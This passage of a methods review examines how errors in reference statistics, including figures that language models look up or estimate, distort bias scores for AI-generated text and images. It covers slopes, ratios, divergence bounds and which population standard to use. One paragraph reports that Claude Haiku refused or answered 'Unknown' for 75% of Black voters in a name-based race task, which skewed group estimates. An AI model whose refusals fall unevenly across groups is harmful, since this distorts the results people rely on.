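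In North Carolina, 73.3% of the sample's Black voters and 20.4% of its White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. BISG probabilities used in this way gave a gap of only 22 points. A newer method, BIRDiE, came much closer. It estimates race and party together, so a voter's party also helps to identify their race. It assumes that a name is no further help in predicting party once race and place are known.

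Pipal and colleagues then checked whether language models could improve the estimates. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small version of Qwen 2.5 to guess each voter's race from the full name, and combined each model's answers with the BISG probabilities. In a further check, they recalibrated the probabilities by fitting them to voters whose race they knew, with and without the language models' answers. This table compares the share of voters whose most likely race was correct with BIRDiE's estimate of the registration gap:

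| Source of the probabilities | Correct predictions | Estimated gap (true gap 52.9) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG alone | 74.1% | 54.9 points | +2.0 |
| BISG and Haiku | 78.3% | 48.9 points | −4.0 |
| BISG and Gemini | 79.4% | 47.5 points | −5.4 |
| BISG and Qwen | 77.9% | 49.5 points | −3.4 |
| Recalibrated BISG alone | 77.4% | 63.2 points | +10.3 |
| Recalibrated BISG and Haiku | 80.0% | 59.5 points | +6.6 |
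| Recalibrated BISG and Gemini | 81.4% | 59.1 points | +6.2 |
| Recalibrated BISG and Qwen | 79.9% | 60.7 points | +7.8 |

All three language models improved on BISG's predictions about individuals, but every estimate of the gap that used their answers was less accurate than the estimate from BISG alone.

The study does not show that language models always make such estimates worse. In the simple combinations, the extra error is small enough that it could be due to chance. The extra error is statistically clear in the recalibrated versions, but recalibration increased error most when no language model was used, and adding the models' answers reversed part of that increase. The answers also slightly improved the cruder method of adding up probabilities, though that method still missed half the gap. The study covers one state and two outcomes (the other was age), and newer models might do better.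 It does show that a method's accuracy on individuals is no guide to the error in a group estimate.

One likely reason for the extra error is that the simple combination counts the surname twice, once in BISG and again in the language model's answer. In the earlier example, suppose the model answers "Black", an answer it gives five times as often for Black people as for others. The formula raises the probability from 83% to 96%. If the model used only the surname, its answer added no new information, and the probability should have stayed at 83%.

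Missing answers also distort estimates when they are more common for some groups than others. Haiku refused or answered "Unknown" for 75% of Black voters but only 18% of Hispanic voters. It labeled 9.7% of the remaining voters as Black, although Black voters made up 25% of the sample. Yet Haiku was right about 89% of the time when it gave a usable answer for a voter from one of the four main groups.

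### Statistics that language models look up

A language model can also supply the reference figure, as in Contreras's study of 13 image generators. He looked up figures for each profession with four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and a model from the search company Perplexity) and used the medians. The models did not always produce four figures, so the medians are based on an average of 3.2 US values and 2.4 global values per profession.

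A median of three values is barely affected by one wild answer, but it will be wrong if two models make the same mistake. A median of two is just the midpoint, and with an average of 2.4 values, many of the global figures must rest on two answers or fewer. A model might take a number from the wrong year or a neighbouring job category, or recall one from its training without opening any table, and you couldn't tell from the median which had happened.

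Contreras treated the small spread between the models' answers as a check on the data. For the global figures, though, a standard deviation of 5.4 points means two answers were about 7.7 points apart, more than some of the effects in the study. The excess of men in the stereotypically female professions was only 2.8 points, so a shared error of three points in the reference would be enough to remove it.

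The paper doesn't list the lookup among its limitations. Contreras also withholds the full set of prompts so that developers can't train their models on them, which makes it hard for others to check the figures job by job. The shortcut was hardly necessary for the US figures, since a person could copy the relevant rows from the official occupation table in an afternoon.

### Estimates of past populations

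Historical images are harder to check because there are often no published statistics to compare them with. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) made 30,000 images with three image generators. Each prompt described a person doing something ordinary, such as cooking or listening to music, in one of ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a plausible breakdown by gender and race for each activity and period, then measured how far the images differed from its estimates.

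They also tested GPT-4o and three other language models against Our World in Data, a website that compiles long-run statistics. The test covered three of the 20 groups of activities (education, agriculture and work) and began with the 19th century, so the 17th and 18th centuries went unchecked. Because the website has no figures on race, the researchers had the models estimate each continent's share of the people involved. GPT-4o had the smallest average error and became the main source of estimates:

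| Language model | Average error | Error in Europe's share, 19th century |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.6 points | 17.1 points |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 4.8 points | 27.6 points |
| Claude | 6.9 points | 46.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.7 points | 13.6 points |

The average makes GPT-4o look more accurate than it is for this purpose, because it counts the gender error twice, once for men and once for women, and that error was only 1.9 points. The average error for the continents was 5.6 points. For Oceania it was 5.8 points, although Oceania has less than 1% of the world's people, so GPT-4o must have estimated its share at several times the true figure. The estimates of race, which the study uses for some of its main findings, were not checked directly.

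Some findings could hold despite errors of this size. In pictures of agriculture, the image generator FLUX.1 showed White people 58 percentage points more often than GPT-4o estimated. In pictures of urban life, the gap was 19 points, hardly more than GPT-4o's error for 19th-century Europe. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe the estimates as reference points for spotting large departures, and say they can't replace historical records or define a correct way to show the past.

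### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A language model's estimate can contain the same stereotype as the output under test. The measured gap is really the difference between two errors:

measured gap = (output share − true share) − (estimated share − true share)

Suppose women did 60% of the cooking in some period, but most surviving texts describe cooking as women's work. A language model trained on those texts estimates the share at 85%. If that estimate is the benchmark, an image generator that learned the same association and draws 85% of cooks as women has a measured gap of zero. A generator that correctly drew 60% would appear to underrepresent women by 25 points. This circularity is strongest when the model estimates from memory, but it can also affect a lookup if the model falls back on what it has learned.

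Asking more models helps only if they make different mistakes. Let each model's error have a standard deviation of σ, and let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors. For *k* models with no average bias,

typical spread between models = σ√(1 − ρ)

typical error of their average = σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The spread between the models' estimates reflects only the part of the error that the models do not share. Contreras's US figures had a spread of about 4.1 points. If three models' errors were independent, their average would typically be off by 2.4 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the same spread would mean the average was typically off by about 8.5 points. The models' answers alone cannot show which case applies. Contreras used medians, so the exact numbers differ, but the problem is the same.

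Models seem to share many errors. Among the North Carolina names they labelled, the three language models were right on 88% to 98% of those pyethnicity had got right, but on only 11% to 21% of those it had got wrong. Ambiguous names explain much of this. A Black voter with a typically White name will mislead any program that uses only the name, so every model can agree and be wrong.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić repeated their analysis of FLUX.1 with LLaMA's estimates in place of GPT-4o's and got nearly the same results. For agriculture, the average departure was 10.7 points with LLaMA and 10.6 with GPT-4o. The choice between those two models therefore hardly mattered, but both sets of estimates could still be wrong, and both models were far off on 19th-century Europe.

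A language model can still help a tester find the right table, as long as a person opens it and copies the number, year and category from the source. Where no table exists, a tester can check the model's estimates against the most similar cases with known answers and report the largest errors along with the average error. This check is barely possible for race in the 17th century, and a broad range from historians would be easier to defend than a single percentage from GPT-4o.

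## How far can errors in the reference move a bias score?

When sources disagree, a tester can use a reference range, from the lowest to the highest value that defensible sources give for the same comparison. The score's formula determines how much the choice within that range matters. An error of a few points barely changes some scores but makes others meaningless.

### Gaps and tipping points

The percentage-point gap is the simplest case, because it moves by exactly as much as the reference does, in the opposite direction. For an output share *p* and a reference range from *L* to *U*,

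lowest gap = p − U

highest gap = p − L

In Gupta and Brown's images, 18% of one version's scientists are women. The reference range is about 20% to 75%, so the gap is between about −57 and −2 points. Including the output's 95% interval of 12% to 27% widens that range to between −63 and +7 points. The direction of a gap is clear only when the output's whole interval lies outside the reference range, and here the two overlap.

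The ends of this range are answers to different questions, one about physicists and the other about psychologists, so there is no reason to treat the midpoint, 47.5%, as more likely than any other value in the range.

A more useful number is the tipping point, the reference value at which a conclusion reverses. For the direction of a gap, the tipping point is the model's output share. If 31% of the people in a model's output are women, the model shows too few women when the reference is above 31% and too many when it is below. Other conclusions have different tipping points. If 49% of a model's florists are women, the model underrepresents women by at least ten points only if the reference is 59% or more.

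Sampling error blurs the tipping point into an interval. The table shows how far the official figure would have to move before it entered that interval, for four results from Gupta and Brown's images:

| Occupation and version | Official share of women | Women in 100 images | 95% interval | Error that would put the direction in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair stylist, SDXL | 92% | 31 | 23% to 41% | 51 points |
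| Florist, version with most women | 65% | 49 | 39% to 59% | 6 points |
| Pilot, SD 3 Medium | 9% | 2 | 1% to 7% | 2 points |
| Pilot, earlier version with fewest women | 9% | 12 | 7% to 20% | None: already in doubt |

No plausible error in the reference figure for hair stylists could reverse the first result. The florist result would hold if the reference were off by a few points, but it might not if the job categories were poorly matched. For pilots, a two-point error is enough to undermine the finding that SD 3 Medium draws too few women. A tester can calculate these margins without knowing the correct reference figure, and can use them to decide which figures are worth checking.

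### Ratios near 50%

Some scores divide by the reference, which makes them much less stable. Contreras built his combined score from the ratio

amplification = (output share − 50%) / (reference share − 50%) − 1

If men hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation and make up 95% of the images, the score is 45/30 − 1, or +50%, so the images exaggerate the imbalance by half. The trouble starts when the reference is close to 50% and the formula divides by almost nothing. Suppose a model's output is 60% men and the reference figure turns out to be one point too high:

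| Reference share of men | Score | Score with the reference one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −67% | −66% |
| 60% | 0% | +11% |
| 55% | +100% | +150% |
| 52% | +400% | +900% |
| 51% | +900% | Undefined |

The ratio is fairly stable for the two groups of professions in Contreras's combined score. For the male-typed group, all the generators together score +38% against the US figures, and lowering the reference by one point raises this to +43%.

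The score would have been badly misleading for the professions without a strong stereotype. Men appeared in 68.3% of those images, and their average share of the jobs was 49.76% in the US figures and 52.75% in the global ones. The score would be about −7,700% with the US figure and +565% with the global one. The US result would look like a huge reduction in bias, even though the images overrepresented men by 18.5 points relative to the US figure and 15.6 points relative to the global one.

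Averaging the professions before calculating the ratio also helped. One of the male-typed professions had only 51.5% men in the US figures. If a generator drew only men for that profession, the profession's score would be +3,233%. The language models that looked up these figures typically disagreed by about four points, and a reference four points higher would cut the score to about +800%.

There is a simple way to tell whether a ratio is safe. An error in the reference changes the fraction in the formula by roughly

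size of the error / distance of the reference from 50%

To keep that change below a tenth, the reference's distance from 50% must be at least ten times its likely error. If the likely error is two percentage points, the reference must be below 30% or above 70%. For occupations nearer 50%, a tester can report the gap instead.

### Slopes and independent errors

Independent errors in the reference figures flatten the regression line, which makes a model seem to exaggerate less than it does. These errors don't average out, even though the slope is fitted to many occupations at once.

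The slope of a fitted straight line is the covariance of the reference and the output (how far they move together) divided by the variance of the reference (its standard deviation squared). If the errors are pure noise, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but add to the variance. Let *S* be the standard deviation of the true shares across occupations and *E* the standard deviation of the errors. Then

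observed slope = true slope × S² / (S² + E²)

Medical researchers know this well, because a single blood pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's usual level. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the same formula for that kind of problem.

A model that reproduces the workforce exactly has a true slope of 1. If the reference figures have a typical error of five points and the occupations' shares of women have a standard deviation of 30 points, the observed slope is 900/925, or 0.97. If the standard deviation is only 10 points, the observed slope is 100/125, or 0.80, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the model narrows the differences between occupations by a fifth.

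Contreras's figures give a sense of how large the effect might be in practice. This table treats the typical disagreement between the language models' lookups as the error, and takes the error's variance out of the observed variance to estimate the true spread:

| Professions and figures | Observed spread | Typical disagreement | Part of the slope that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, US | 29.5 points | 4.1 points | 98% |
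| Female-typed, US | 10.7 points | 4.1 points | 85% |
| All, global | 29.3 points | 5.4 points | 97% |
| Female-typed, global | 9.0 points | 5.4 points | 64% |

These estimates are rough, because disagreement between lookups is only a loose guide to their error. Still, a slope fitted to all the professions is fairly reliable, while one fitted to the female-typed professions alone could be badly off.

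Noise also lowers correlations, by the square root of the same factor. For the female-typed professions and US figures, removing the noise would raise the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.49. Errors in the lookups therefore explain little of the low correlations within each group.

### When the formula for slopes fails

The formula holds only if the errors in the reference are unrelated both to the true shares and to the errors in the output, as *Regression dilution bias* explains. Reference figures from a language model may break the second condition if that model has the same stereotype as the one under test. When the reference and the output for a job are both six percentage points too high, the job's point stays on the line, and the fit looks better than it should.

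Contreras's data show a faint sign of this. The lookups gave less consistent results for the global figures than for the US ones, so noise should have weakened the global correlations more. Yet for the female-typed professions, the correlation was 0.58 with the global figures and 0.45 with the US ones. With 25 professions, this could easily be chance, or the images may really resemble the global workforce more closely.

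Another exception is a reference that uses averages for broad categories. Suppose a tester has no separate figures for physicists and biologists, so gives both the average for all scientists. The true shares then scatter around the reference, rather than the reference around the true shares, and this does not flatten a simple straight-line regression. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes the same effect in research on radon, a radioactive gas. Researchers who lacked a reading for someone's home used the average for the area, which did not bias the slope as long as the averages were exact and homes varied equally within each area. For a bias test, the jobs must also be typical of their categories on average. A list made up of the most male-dominated job in each category would not meet this condition.

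An error shared by all the reference figures changes the intercept of a straight-line fit but not its slope. If every figure is five percentage points too high, every plotted point moves right by that amount, and a model that matches the workforce seems to produce five percentage points too few women in every case. Contreras's switch from US to global figures was close to this kind of change, since all three group averages rose by about three percentage points.

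On the log-odds scale that van der Linden and colleagues used, a shared error can also change the slope. Adding five percentage points raises the log-odds by 0.20 when the share is 50% but by 0.75 when it is 5%, so the plotted points move right by different amounts.

### Correcting a slope

If a tester can estimate the size of independent errors, they can correct the observed slope by dividing it by the factor that flattened it, a method called regression calibration. In *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, Nab and Groenwold (2021) compared this method with simulation-extrapolation, whichOK adds extra noise to the data, measures how the slope shrinks and extrapolates back to zero noise. They tested both on simulated medical data and supplied the information needed to estimate the errors correctly. Regression calibration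 had a median bias of 0.8%, against −19.0% for simulation-extrapolation.

The correction makes the result less precise. In one of Nab and Groenwold's real examples, which related blood pressure to a measure of kidney function, it raised the slope from 1.18 to 2.04 and widened the 95% interval from (0.14, 2.23) to (0.22, 4.23).

Bias testers will rarely know the size of the error, but they can try several values. Suppose the observed slope is 0.80 and the reference figures have a standard deviation of 11.2 points:

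| Assumed error | Part of the slope that remains | Corrected slope | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 93% | 0.86 | The model narrows the differences |
| 5 points | 80% | 1.00 | The model matches the workforce |
| 7 points | 61% | 1.32 | The model exaggerates the differences |

The smallest reference error that would change the conclusion here is five points. If the tester can't rule out errors that large, they can't tell from the slope whether the model exaggerates.

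The same reasoning mostly supports van der Linden and colleagues' results. Their pooled slope for women was 1.17, above the neutral value of 1. Independent errors push a slope toward zero, so they could have hidden some exaggeration but are unlikely to have produced it. For Black workers the slope was about 0.11. For independent errors alone to reduce a slope of 1 that far, the typical error would have to be about 2.8 times the real spread between occupations, which is hard to believe of official figures. That estimate is only a rough guide because van der Linden and colleagues used logistic regression. Nab and Groenwold point out that the formula is approximate for that method and works best when the errors or effects are small.

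### A limit on changes in divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence has no simple rule like the one for gaps, but its square root does. Zheng and colleagues use the rule to limit how much a change of reference can matter. Write d(A, B) for the square root of the divergence between two distributions. For any output *q* and any two references *P* and *Q*,

| d(q, P) − d(q, Q) | ≤ d(P, Q)

In words, replacing one reference with another changes the score by at most the distance between the references.

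The proof uses the triangle inequality, which mathematicians have shown holds for this square root. The distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third, so d(q, P) ≤ d(q, Q) + d(Q, P). This means d(q, P) exceeds d(q, Q) by at most d(P, Q). Swapping *P* and *Q* shows that d(q, Q) exceeds d(q, P) by at most the same amount.

For the model whose American CEOs were 77% women, the numbers are:

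| Comparison | Divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Output (77%) and chief executives (33%) | 0.146 | 0.383 |
| Output (77%) and parity (50%) | 0.058 | 0.240 |
| Chief executives (33%) and parity (50%) | 0.022 | 0.147 |

Switching from the workforce figure to parity lowers the square root of the divergence by 0.142, just inside the limit of 0.147. The square root is necessary because the divergence itself (middle column) falls by 0.089, about four times the divergence between the two references.

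A tester can work out this limit before generating any output, because it depends only on the references and is the same for every model. The limit can also show whether a finding holds under the other reference. The output is 0.383 from the workforce figure and the two references are 0.147 apart, so the output must be at least 0.383 − 0.147 = 0.236 from parity, which means the model doesn't match parity either. With more than two candidate references, the score can vary by at most the largest distance between any two of them.

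The same error in percentage points matters more for small groups. The distance between 50% and 55% is 0.04, while that between 5% and 10% is 0.08. An uncertain figure for a small religious minority can therefore move the score more than an equally uncertain figure for women.

Taking square roots doesn't change which of two divergences is larger, but the square root of an average is not the same as the average of the square roots. Testers who combine many occupations or countries therefore have to take the square root of each divergence before averaging, as Zheng and colleagues did.

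### Which model is less biased?

Rankings can reverse even when every output share is exact. Suppose that 30% of one model's CEOs are women and 45% of another's:

| Reference | Distance for the 30% model | Distance for the 45% model | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3 points | 12 points | 30% model |
| 50% | 20 points | 5 points | 45% model |

The two models are equally close to the reference if the true figure is 37.5%, halfway between them. If the whole reference range lies below 37.5%, the 30% model is closer whichever figure is right, and if the whole range lies above it, the 45% model is closer. If the range includes 37.5%, the ranking depends on which figure is right.

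The 15-point difference between the two models doesn't depend on the reference, so a tester can always report which one produces more women. But the tester needs the reference to claim that one model is less biased.

The halfway point also has sampling error. With 100 outputs from each model, its 95% interval is about 31–44%, so even if the 33% reference had no error, we couldn't tell which model is closer to it. With 1,000 outputs each, the interval narrows to 35–40%, and the 30% model is clearly closer to 33%.

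Zheng and colleagues found reversals of this kind in their combined score for race and ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly closer to population figures than Qwen3.7-Max was, with a divergence of 0.599 against 0.606, but Qwen was closer to equal shares for every category, at 0.536 against 0.558. A blend of 80% population shares and 20% equal shares was enough to put Qwen ahead of Claude and Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Kimi K3. These models were almost tied, so the reversals are poor evidence of how different the models are, but they would have changed the order in a published league table.

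Better reference figures alone would not make rankings dependable. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, gave ten language models ten tests of occupational gender bias, most of which use no population figures. Two tests found almost nothing because the models usually gave neutral answers. The other eight detected bias but ranked the models differently. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.07, while random rankings averaged 0.12.

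The tests may have disagreed because the ten models were too similar to rank. To check this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Some tests then gave more consistent results across their own questions, but the tests still did not agree with each other. Among the six weaker models alone, W was 0.11, again no better than chance. Guey and colleagues think the tests measure different things. They acknowledge that with so few models and tests, they can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

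### What more outputs can fix

Generating more text or images reduces the sampling error in the output share but does not reduce any error in the reference. Suppose that 77% of the CEOs a model generates are women, the tester uses a reference of 33%, and the correct figure is 38%. The measured gap is 44 points, while the correct gap is 39. With 30 outputs, the 95% interval for the measured gap runs from 26 to 55 points and includes the correct value. With 10,000 outputs and the same 77%, the interval runs from about 43 to 45 points and excludes the correct value.

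Zheng and colleagues use their limit on divergence to separate three sources of error. The first is the difference between a sample and the model's long-run behaviour. The second is the difference between an official figure and the population it is supposed to describe, and the third is the difference between the chosen comparator and the one that ought to be the standard, if there is one. The error in the score is at most the sum of the three distances. Here is an invented case:

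| Source of error | Figure used | Correct figure | Distance | Do more outputs help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 77% women in the sample | 70% in the long run | 0.067 | Yes |
| Measurement | 33% in the survey | 35% in the workforce | 0.018 | No |
| Choice of comparator | 35% in the workforce | 50%, if parity is the right standard | 0.129 | No |

The three distances add up to 0.214, and the actual error in the score is 0.208. The first distance would disappear with unlimited outputs, but the other two would still allow an error of up to 0.147. A better survey could reduce the second distance, but more data would not reduce the third, because it depends on an argument about what the output should look like.

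A tester can reasonably stop generating outputs once the sampling error is about a third of the likely error in the reference. If the two errors are independent, removing the remaining sampling error would reduce the combined error by only about 5%. For an output share of 77% and a reference that could be off by five points, about 640 outputs are enough to reach that point. After that, improving the reference figure is a better use of the tester's time.

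Larger samples are still useful for comparing models directly, since errors in a population figure cannot affect that comparison. The 15-point difference between 30% and 45% has a margin of error of 13 points either way with 100 outputs from each model, and 1.3 points with 10,000.

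## Should a model's output match the population at all?

Even if the official figures were perfect and women held exactly 33.0% of American chief executive jobs, a tester would need a reason to want the same share among the CEOs a model invents. Researchers have proposed using the workforce, equal shares, the training data or the resident population as the standard, and some argue that the right choice depends on the request.

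### Matching the facts

A model that portrayed half of all nurses as men would give readers a false idea of who works in nursing. Someone who used it to simulate a hospital's staff would get too many male nurses. Official statistics also give testers who disagree about fairness a standard that none of them created.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, built a bias measure on this idea. In one of their tests, a model reads a sentence about, say, a labourer and a receptionist, in which "she" could refer to either. It must pick one of the two or answer "unknown". Each job then gets a score:

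score = share of answers picking the job for a woman − share picking it for a man

If the answers matched the workforce, the score would be twice women's share of the job, minus one, so a job with 80% women would score +0.6. Ko and colleagues fit a line through the scores and the official shares, and a slope of 2 means the model follows the statistics. They also report the average absolute score, which is zero for a model that treats women and men alike.

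| Model | Average imbalance | "Unknown" answers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.070 | 48.9% | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.269 | 5.9% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 0.242 | 17.0% | −0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.574 | 0.1% | 2.10 |

GPT-4o mini is the most biased model in this table if the standard is equal treatment and the least biased if the standard is the workforce. The two models in the middle best show why statistics are useful, because a test of equal treatment alone would miss the difference between them. Their imbalance is almost the same, but the Llama model tended to link jobs with the gender that usually holds them, while the Qwen model tended to link them with the other gender.

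Ko and colleagues also surveyed 58 people, 25 of whom had a background in AI ethics or a related field. Half the participants answered questions about a man living in the United States and half about a woman. For each of ten pairs of jobs, they chose the least objectionable answer an AI could give when asked which job was more suitable. The options were the two jobs and "not sure". The average imbalance was 0.479, the slope was 1.414, and people chose "not sure" 25.5% of the time (32.0% among the experts). Ko and colleagues conclude that people tend to prefer answers that follow real-world statistics.

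The survey only weakly supports that conclusion. Participants judged single answers to a question that invites a stereotype. They didn't compare a set of 100 CEOs containing 33 women with one containing 50, so we don't know which they would have preferred.

Participants may simply have known which job in each pair was the "women's job", which would also explain the numbers. Ko and colleagues chose jobs with women's shares spread roughly evenly from low to high. If people had leaned toward the stereotypical job by the same 47 points every time, whether women held 60% or 90% of the posts, the average imbalance would have been 0.47 and the slope about 1.4, very close to the real results. If they had instead followed the actual shares closely enough to produce the same slope, the imbalance would have been only about 0.35.

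The main objection to matching a model's output to the population would remain even with a better survey. A story about an invented CEO is not a claim about how many real CEOs are women. The workforce also partly reflects who had access to education and whom employers were willing to promote. Anyone who wants the model to reproduce those results in fiction needs a reason beyond the accuracy of the statistics.

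### Equal shares

Parity avoids this problem because it doesn't treat any existing distribution as correct. It needs no statistics, so it works even in countries that publish none, and it guarantees that small groups appear. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, counts how often a model's text mentions each group and measures how far the counts are from equal. It defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" (quoted in Wang, Phan and colleagues, *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, 2025).

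For women and men, parity and the resident population give almost the same answer. With more than two groups, parity depends on how someone has drawn the categories. The census categories that Zheng and colleagues collected for their study of invented characters show how much:

| Place | Race or ethnicity categories | Of which Asian | Asian share of residents | Asian share under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
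| United States | 8 | 1 | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| England and Wales | 5 | 1 | 9.3% | 20.0% |
| Canada | 13 | 7 | 17.4% | 53.8% |

Under parity, more than half of a model's Canadian characters would have to be Asian, mainly because Canada's statistics list groups such as Korean, Japanese and Filipino separately. If Canada merged its seven Asian categories into one, the required share would fall from 54% to 14% without any change in the population. Matching population shares avoids this problem, because splitting a category divides its share between the parts and leaves the total the same.

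Equal shares for groups also represent individual people very unequally. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of US residents in these figures, and non-Hispanic White people are 57.8%. If each group got one-eighth of the characters, that would give each Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander about 300 times as much representation as each non-Hispanic White resident.

A defender of parity could require only that every group appear sometimes, instead of in exactly equal shares. That seems a better way to protect small groups, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a minimum does not specify a full distribution. The tester must still decide which groups the minimum covers, how high to set it and how to divide the remaining outputs.

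### Matching the training data

Comparing a model's output with its training data is a narrower test, of whether the model added to a bias that was already there. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the output, the model seems to have increased the bias.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion, whose training images and captions were public. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations and four prompts, and compared them with training images whose captions named the same occupation. Their measure of amplification was

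amplification = |women's share in the output − 50| − |women's share in the training images − 50|

The engineers in the example would score 40 − 25 = 15 points. On average, the real model scored 12.57 points.

Most of this gap came from the choice of training images. More than half the captions stated a gender, whereas the prompts never did. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job: 68% of the female mechanics had captions that stated their gender, but only 30% of the male mechanics did. The full set of captions for a male-dominated job therefore contains many explicitly labelled women, and a prompt for "a mechanic" more closely resembles the captions without such labels. As Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike, the amplification shrank:

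| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |
| Captions without gender words used as the prompts | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 figure is less impressive than it looks because many of those captions specified a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. The 2.05 figure is a fairer measure. The researchers also left out occupations whose majority gender differed between the training images and the output, so the averages may miss part of a general shift toward men or women.

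The output can still be harmful. A user who asks for an engineer gets a woman only 10% of the time, however the training images were captioned. Seshadri and colleagues say that comparisons with training data and with real-world statistics answer different questions, and that a model may be undesirable even if it only preserves the bias in its data. Training data is therefore useful for finding the cause of a skew, but there is no obvious reason why a model's output should match a collection of images scraped from the web.

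Later audits have mostly been unable to repeat the check because developers rarely publish the training data for their leading models. For example, van der Linden and colleagues compared language models with the workforce and found that the models exaggerate the gender differences between jobs. The exaggeration could have come from the models or from their training data.

### Requests for facts and requests for people

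A model should use population statistics when a user asks which sex lives longer, but it should not use crime rates by race when a user asks which of four people stole something from a shop. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of request using 19 US statistics, including income, voter turnout and life expectancy. The factual questions asked which group had the highest or lowest figure. The other questions described an everyday situation and asked the model to choose among four random people. A fair model was supposed to favour no group in these choices.

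Huang and colleagues proved that a model can't be both accurate and evenly spread on the same question. If it gives the right answer with probability *a*, its answers are most even when the other *k* − 1 options share the rest equally. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (perfectly even), the maximum is

maximum evenness = [ −a log a − (1 − a) log( (1 − a) / (k − 1) ) ] / log k

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47, and one that is always right scores 0. This trade-off between accuracy and the score applies only within a single question, so a model can still give the facts when someone asks for them and ignore group averages when judging a person.

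The six language models did roughly that. GPT-4o correctly answered 95.6% of the factual questions about gender but only 54.6% of those about race, where guessing would get 25%. All six models averaged at least 97 out of 100 for fairness on the questions about individuals. The four image generators scored close to chance on the factual requests, and their fairness scores ranged from 61 to 91.

However, the fairness scores make the models look fairer than they are. When Huang and colleagues put a true statistic in the prompt, such as which race had the highest rate, the language models chose a person of that race in 44% to 53% of cases, against 25% by chance. The formula also gives a perfect score to a model that always chooses the same group, such as an image generator that draws only White men, because its answer doesn't change with the question.

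Wang and colleagues similarly divide bias tests into descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, and normative tests, which require a value judgement. They also identify what they call correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", where the prompt leaves it unclear whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. A request to invent a CEO is a correlation test. Of the 37 earlier benchmarks they reviewed, more than half contained correlation tests, and 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

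They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to measure "difference awareness", the ability to recognise when groups really do differ. In half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question asks whether a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The main score is the share of the first half that a model gets right. A second score guards against models that see differences everywhere:

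contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was right)

A model that correctly distinguished the groups in 600 questions and wrongly did so in 400 others would score 0.6.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation said instead that neither sex was. These wrong answers are good evidence against using parity as a standard for factual questions.

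The questions about values are less clear-cut, because Wang and colleagues had to choose the values. One set asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or White Americans into an occupation. The "right" answer depends on whether Black workers are underrepresented in it, so a population figure determines the answer only if one already accepts affirmative action. Wang and colleagues recognise this and let users choose which sets of questions to apply.

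In a follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the situation called for different treatment and then answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

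The improvement doesn't show that the models can identify when differences matter. Different treatment was correct for half the questions in each set, but GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 96.7% of the recruitment questions and 10.6% of the cultural appropriation questions that way. In two of the four sets, replacing the model's first-stage decision with either the right answer or the wrong one made little difference to the final results. Part of the gain may come from pushing models to distinguish between groups in general, which raises the main score whether or not they have become better at identifying when to do so.

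Researchers are now extending this approach to longer answers. For instance, *F²Bench* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for factual differences between groups in 2,568 open-ended tasks. It found fairness problems in every model tested.

None of this determines how many invented CEOs should be women, because a request to invent people is neither a factual question nor a judgement about a real person. For such requests, Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user choose where possible. Google Translate does this for a Turkish sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun, offering both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". This works well for one sentence, but less well for a user who wants 200 characters for a game and doesn't want to specify each one.

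### The argument for resident population

Zheng and colleagues deal with exactly this case. They argue that nobody can read a target off the data, and that a tester has to defend four decisions before using one:

| Decision | Their answer |
|---|---|
| What do repeated outputs distribute, and for what use? | The possibility of appearing in a role, such as doctor or CEO, in a present-day society |
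| Whose representation counts? | The residents of the place named in the prompt |
| How much does each person count? | Everyone counts equally |
| Which data measure this? | Official figures on the resident population |

The first decision shifts the question from single characters to patterns across many characters. For example, it may matter if a model never invents a Muslim doctor in a country with many Muslims.

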